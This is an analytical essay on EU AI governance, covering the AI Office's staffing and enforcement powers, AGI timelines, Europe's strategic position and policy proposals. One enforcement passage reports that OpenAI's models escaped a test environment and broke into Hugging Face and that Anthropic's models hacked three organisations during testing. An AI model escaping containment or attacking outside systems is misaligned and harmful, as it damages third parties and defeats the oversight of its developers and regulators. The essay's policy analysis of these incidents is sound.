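The panel was also set up late. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. The panel did not exist for the first ten of those twelve months.

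### Whether one office should do everything

Petropoulos and Reddel also doubt that safety, regulation and innovation belong in one organisation, since "many of those ambitions conflict". They give no example, but the French company Mistral could be one. The EU wants it to succeed, and the AI Office may one day have to investigate it. Officials whose colleagues promote European AI might treat Mistral leniently, and American companies would suspect favouritism even if there were none.

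Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in the op-ed that if the Commission's rules made it impossible to recruit outside scientists, the Office might have to concentrate on regulation and leave the development of trustworthy AI to a CERN for AI. But they want scientists in the Office largely because regulating advanced models is so difficult, so a narrower Office would have the same vacancies. They partly concede this when they say that the split "would not change the fundamentals".

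Reddel's worry about unfocused institutions extended beyond the AI Act to research policy. He later criticised the Commission's strategy for AI in science for "trying to do too many things at once". In a press release from the Centre for Future Generations, he listed three options: giving academics access to compute, creating an innovation agency modelled on ARPA, or building a frontier laboratory. He warned that spreading money across all three could undercut each one.

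There is a decent case for keeping the AI Office's tasks together, because people who understand advanced models are scarce and the same knowledge helps officials choose research projects and judge a company's safety report. Abate's job covers innovation and adoption as well as model testing. Safety may also help AI spread. *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, an institutional report from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that independent evaluation would give companies the confidence to use AI. That is plausible over a decade, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide this month whether to delay a European model.

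Splitting safety from regulation would be a mistake, because the safety unit's researchers can tell the compliance unit whether a developer's tests are sound. Innovation is easier to separate. About half of the Office's staff work outside safety and compliance, and its other units cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health, according to the European Commission. Moving these units to another department would take few specialists away from enforcement. The Commission as a whole would still both promote and regulate AI, since it invests over €1 billion a year in AI research and innovation, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

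### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, interview their staff and require access to their models. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach, it can order a fix, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The procedural rules followed on 10 August. They cover the technical means of access to a model and the developer's right to answer preliminary findings in writing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

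The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Employees may know about problems that don't appear in any safety report, but Soder and Prović warn that the EU's whistleblower directive probably wouldn't protect those working in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

In the first reported use of the new powers, the Commission had by early September asked selected, unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

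In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), relying on a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

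By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested another reading, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. More scientists in the AI Office won't settle that legal question, but they would matter if the Commission's reading prevailed, because the Commission would then have to show that the companies should have foreseen what their models could do and contained them better.

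The Commission will also need the political will to act. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in the summer, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Even if the two investigations are delayed until January, they would open within those six months. Touzet wants the Office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models.

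## Preparing Europe for artificial general intelligence

In December 2025, Reddel, Negele and nine other researchers from CFG, RAND and several universities concluded that Europe was not prepared for AGI. They reviewed about 300 sources and judged that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and that it could change the balance of power between states.

### How soon AGI could arrive

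Negele and colleagues' definition of AGI covers most economically useful cognitive work but not physical labour. OpenAI's definition arguably includes physical work, which sets a higher bar. Other researchers would speak of AGI once AI could automate AI research, or science more broadly. Negele and colleagues think those milestones could come first, because they are easier to measure. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore have different events in mind.

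Part of the evidence is the growth in the inputs to AI models. Since 2020, developers have increased the computation used to train leading models about fivefold a year, and the training data 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms also halve, every eight months, the computation needed for a given result, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Together, the extra computation and better algorithms amount to roughly 15-fold growth a year.

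METR tracks AI capabilities by timing people on software tasks and finding the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months. If the trend continued, agents would complete half of all month-long software tasks by 2031.

Negele and colleagues found no obstacle that would clearly stop this growth. Training data seemed a likely one, because developers had used most of the good text on the internet by late 2024. Developers have since made further gains by letting models attempt problems with checkable answers, such as code, and learn from the results. Electricity supply may slow growth, since AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total capacity. But growth rates can't show how much computation AGI would take, or whether more computation is enough. Success on well-defined software tasks is also weak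 evidence about jobs that depend on undocumented knowledge.

Forecasts address the date directly, though what they measure is opinion. The authors draw on surveys, on the forecasting site Metaculus and on a review by Epoch AI, among others:

| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | High-level machine intelligence | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s |
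| Metaculus, late 2024 | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
| Epoch AI's average of explicit models, 2023 | AI with an impact like the industrial revolution | 8% by 2030, 27% by 2050 |
| Epoch AI's average of personal judgements, 2023 | AI with an impact like the industrial revolution | 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 |

Opinion on when AGI will arrive has clearly shifted since 2020, when the median Metaculus forecast put it about 50 years away. But the surveyed researchers gave inconsistent answers, and progress had repeatedly surprised them. Forecasters also react to the same new models and read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Company leaders have suggested two to five years. They know what their laboratories will release next, but they have an interest in sounding optimistic.

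The authors chose the range of 2030 to 2040 by judgement rather than calculating it from the trends or forecasts. Epoch AI's average of explicit models gives a much later date, although it predates several years of progress. The report's argument depends only on the weaker claim that AGI is likely enough soon for policymakers to plan for it. Even an 8% chance of AGI by 2030 would justify some planning if the effects could be as large as the authors think.

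Two forecasts from November 2026 fall at either end of the report's range. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both milestones are more demanding than AGI as Negele and colleagues define it, so Patel and Erdil would presumably expect AGI in that sense sooner. These are only two people's forecasts, but they give no reason to think the report's range is too early.

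### What AGI could do to the balance of power

The economic argument starts from the size of the workforce, which limits how much a country can produce. If AI could do people's jobs more cheaply, that limit would disappear, and countries with AGI could outgrow the rest. They could also decide who else got access to it and on what terms. Economists disagree enormously about the effect. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add 1.1–1.6% to GDP over ten years, while others predict growth of well over 10% a year.

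AGI could help armies coordinate large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons and confuse an enemy with decoys. Some writers expect automated research to produce weapons that decide a war outright. Negele and colleagues point out that such weapons have been rare in history, and they do not treat explosive growth or military dominance as inevitable.

Fear of these effects could cause conflict before anyone builds AGI. A state that expected to fall behind might skimp on safety tests, cut off a rival's chip supply or attack its data centres. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, as the threat of nuclear retaliation did. Critics reply that an AI project would be very hard to disable and that attempts to do so might escalate the conflict.

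The authors also worry that a small group within a state could use AI systems loyal only to itself to carry out a coup, without needing soldiers or officials who might refuse. Making AI obey its owners would not prevent this, so they argue that democratic checks matter as much as technical safety.

### Europe's readiness and the request for a plan

Negele and colleagues ask whether European governments understand AI developments, whether Europe has the resources and bargaining power to respond, and whether its policies fit together. Their answer to the first question is mixed. The AI Office has expertise but no mandate for defence or national security. France was the only EU country with an AI safety institute, INESIA, which is a network of existing bodies. Germany did not take part in the international network of such institutes.

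The authors put European models six to twelve months behind the leaders and Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, against 75% for the United States. The compute shares are less reliable than they look, because the underlying dataset covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines. European industry also paid 158% more for electricity than American industry in 2023. In a McKinsey survey, 80% of European respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, close to the 82% in North America.

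Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print nearly all advanced AI chips. But ASML depends on American technology, including the lasers from its Cymer division, which gives the US government leverage over it. European policy is also fragmented. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money, and many tax and budget decisions need every member state to agree.

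The authors ask the Commission's president to order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Draghi's report on competitiveness, rather than proposing policies themselves. A lead author with political standing and technical credibility would deliver it, ideally within six months. The team could pay several times normal EU salaries and hire people of any nationality. It would examine how Europe can profit from AGI without becoming dependent, how to prepare society for rapid change, and how to keep the world stable. National leaders would then discuss the findings at the European Council.

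Another report is a modest thing to ask for after such a warning. A year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues reply that the report still changed how the EU discusses competitiveness, and that acting without a plan could be very expensive, for example if a government spent hundreds of billions on data centres just before a technical change made them unsuitable. They are right that six months of expert work is cheap by comparison. But better analysis would not by itself get 27 governments to agree on money, and their own audit includes this difficulty among Europe's main weaknesses.

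### Policies for several futures

Some of the same people soon proposed policies themselves. In the first half of 2026, *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, set out twenty options for Europe. Reddel is the fourth of its six authors. The lead author, David Janků, had moved to Arq by June, according to *Future-Proofing Europe*, Brussels AGI Collective's notice for an event about the report.

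The authors look for options that would work in five futures. AI progress slows in "Plateau", and a few companies dominate in "Big AI". In "Arms Race" the United States and China compete, and in "Diplomacy" a serious incident or credible evidence of danger pushes governments to cooperate. In "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own improvement.

A robust option suits a government that doesn't trust anyone's odds on these futures. The following example uses invented payoffs to show how such a government could choose between three policies:

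| Policy | AI advances fast | AI advances steadily | AI stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 10 | 4 | −6 | 8 |
| Wait | −8 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Prepare | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. If AI stalls, waiting has a payoff of 2 and building has a payoff of −6, so building has a regret of 8. Waiting has the largest regret, 18, if AI advances fast. Preparing is not the best choice in any future, but its regret never exceeds 5, so it has the smallest maximum regret. A government that trusted its probability estimates might still choose to build. If it gave the three futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, building would have an average payoff of 5.0, compared with 3.4 for preparing.

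The annex to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* describes a much looser method. CFG listed more than forty options, mainly from the AGI report and its own scenarios. Seven staff members scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, judged how well it would work in each future, and voted for their ten favourites.

This falls short of the standard in the example, and of the one Reddel used in his Delft thesis. The published notes describe how useful each option would be in each future, but they don't estimate the loss if a government chose it and the wrong future arrived. In the table, this would mean including building's 10 and 4 but leaving out the −6. The favourites vote also rewards options that the staff liked, whether or not they were robust. CERN for AI made the final twenty, but the scorers came from the organisation that had promoted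 it since 2024, and it is hard to know whether outside scorers would have included it.

The paper acknowledges that its scores are subjective and that its method ignores how the options affect one another. The second gap matters because the paper scores the options one by one but recommends them as a package, telling governments not to pick and choose. A numerical model might only have added false precision, since nobody has equations for AI politics like those in a climate model. Outside scorers and a rough estimate of each option's worst case would have been easier to add than such a model.

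The paper rates six options as very urgent: a unified capital market, better pay for AI experts in government, zones with fast permits for data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, research on safer open models, and basic safety science.

The evidence is strongest for cyber defence. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model Claude to break into several major targets. Attackers can adopt a new tool immediately, whereas public bodies have to follow procurement and data-protection rules. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to use AI to detect intrusions and repair weaknesses quickly. It proposes that Europe fully control the systems for the most sensitive uses and buy commercial ones for routine work.

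Work on safer open models is less likely to succeed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can cheaply retrain it to remove the safeguards. Researchers are trying to prevent this, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but the authors accept that complete protection may be impossible. They think the attempt is worthwhile because Europe can run and modify open models under its own laws. If it fails, Europe will have to choose between dangerous models and restrictions that make it more dependent on foreign companies.

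The authors also want high-security data centres for intelligence, defence and critical infrastructure. France and Germany could build their own, and smaller countries could share. These centres could provide spare compute in a crisis.

On semiconductors, they reject the EU's target of a 20% share of the world market, which they say would require more than €250 billion. They would protect technologies that other countries can't easily replace, such as ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics. If another country threatened Europe's chip supply, the EU could restrict research access, licences or maintenance in stages. This goes further than the AGI report, which mentioned withholding maintenance only as an extreme hypothetical, not a recommendation. Washington's hold over ASML would make the threat risky to use against the United States.

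### The Europe 2031 scenario

*Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario that Juijn and Petropoulos co-wrote in a private capacity and without Reddel, describes what might happen if Europe did too little. Its *Summary* (2026) calls Europe's current response "ten to a hundred times too small". In the scenario, the United States rations advanced AI by country in 2029 and tries to take control of ASML in 2031. To avoid this, *Europe 2031* recommends tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, an alliance of middle powers, labour-market reform and investment in robotics.

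Within days of the story's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, as Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong* (2026) noted. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order gave the story some support by showing that Washington could cut off access, but it was much milder than the lasting rationing in the story.

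Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* quotes Juijn calling the Commission's latest data-centre proposal "too little, too late". The Commission expected the expansion to need €200 billion by 2036, and Juijn said American cloud companies were spending that much every quarter. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, argues that Europe's dependence extends beyond access to the best models, and more data centres would not necessarily fix that.

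A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, makes the more basic objection that the case for data centres rests on unstated assumptions. One is that the United States would keep its promises. The scenario recommends that Europe work with American providers in return for guaranteed access to advanced AI. Yet in its own plot, Washington's rationing halves the compute that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies, so the recommendation needs a reason to expect the guarantee to hold.

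On the scenario's website, the authors say that it is not a prediction and that they don't want to hide behind fiction, and they invite corrections. They explain that they focused on sovereignty because Europe needs leverage before it can reduce AI risks. This is a reasonable defence of their choice of subject, but it doesn't supply the missing assumptions.

The scenario also raises a problem for *AI Preparedness*, which Juijn co-signed. In the story, organisations that have switched to European AI suffer most in a wave of ransomware attacks, because their defences are out of date. Full European control of the most sensitive cyber defences would carry the same risk on a smaller scale.

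### Europe's role in AI safety and global governance

In *AI Preparedness*, Reddel and his co-authors say that Europe is unlikely to build models that compete with the best American and Chinese ones, and that some assumptions behind the earlier plans for a CERN for AI are out of date. They still want the laboratory, but with more emphasis on safety methods, neglected lines of research and the expertise to check foreign developers' claims. This version is easier to defend than the 2024 plan because the laboratory could be useful without building the best models.

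They also want the Commission to promote the safety chapter of the Code of Practice abroad. Under mutual recognition, a company that followed the Code would also satisfy regulators in countries such as Britain and Japan. Companies would benefit from one set of rules, but only while the European market was worth the effort of complying. They warn that developers could otherwise offer different features in Europe and keep their old practices elsewhere.

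Their most ambitious idea is for Europe to help verify agreements between the United States and China. Inspectors would need to know where developers were training large models and what those models could do. Possible tools include chips that report their location, records that reveal tampering, and cryptographic tests that don't expose a model's design. They argue that neither superpower would trust the other's inspectors, so Europe could carry out the inspections, much as Vienna provided neutral ground during the Cold War.

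But Austria was neutral, and most EU countries belong to NATO. The Netherlands has already blocked exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China under American pressure, and *AI Preparedness* recommends using chip technology as leverage. China would have good reason to doubt such an inspector. The paper suggests examining American and Chinese models in Europe's high-security data centres, but those would also serve European intelligence and defence. The proposed security levels, SL3 or SL4, are below the top of RAND's scale. The paper acknowledges that both powers would have to agree and that Europe might appear to take sides.

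A more realistic role for Europe would be to develop the tools and let both sides inspect them. Negele and colleagues suggest that Europe could provide verification hardware as a public good, which would require less trust in Europe as a judge. They list options for an agreement, including a global pause beyond set risk thresholds, a single international AGI project and a market-led system, but leave the choice to the preparedness report.
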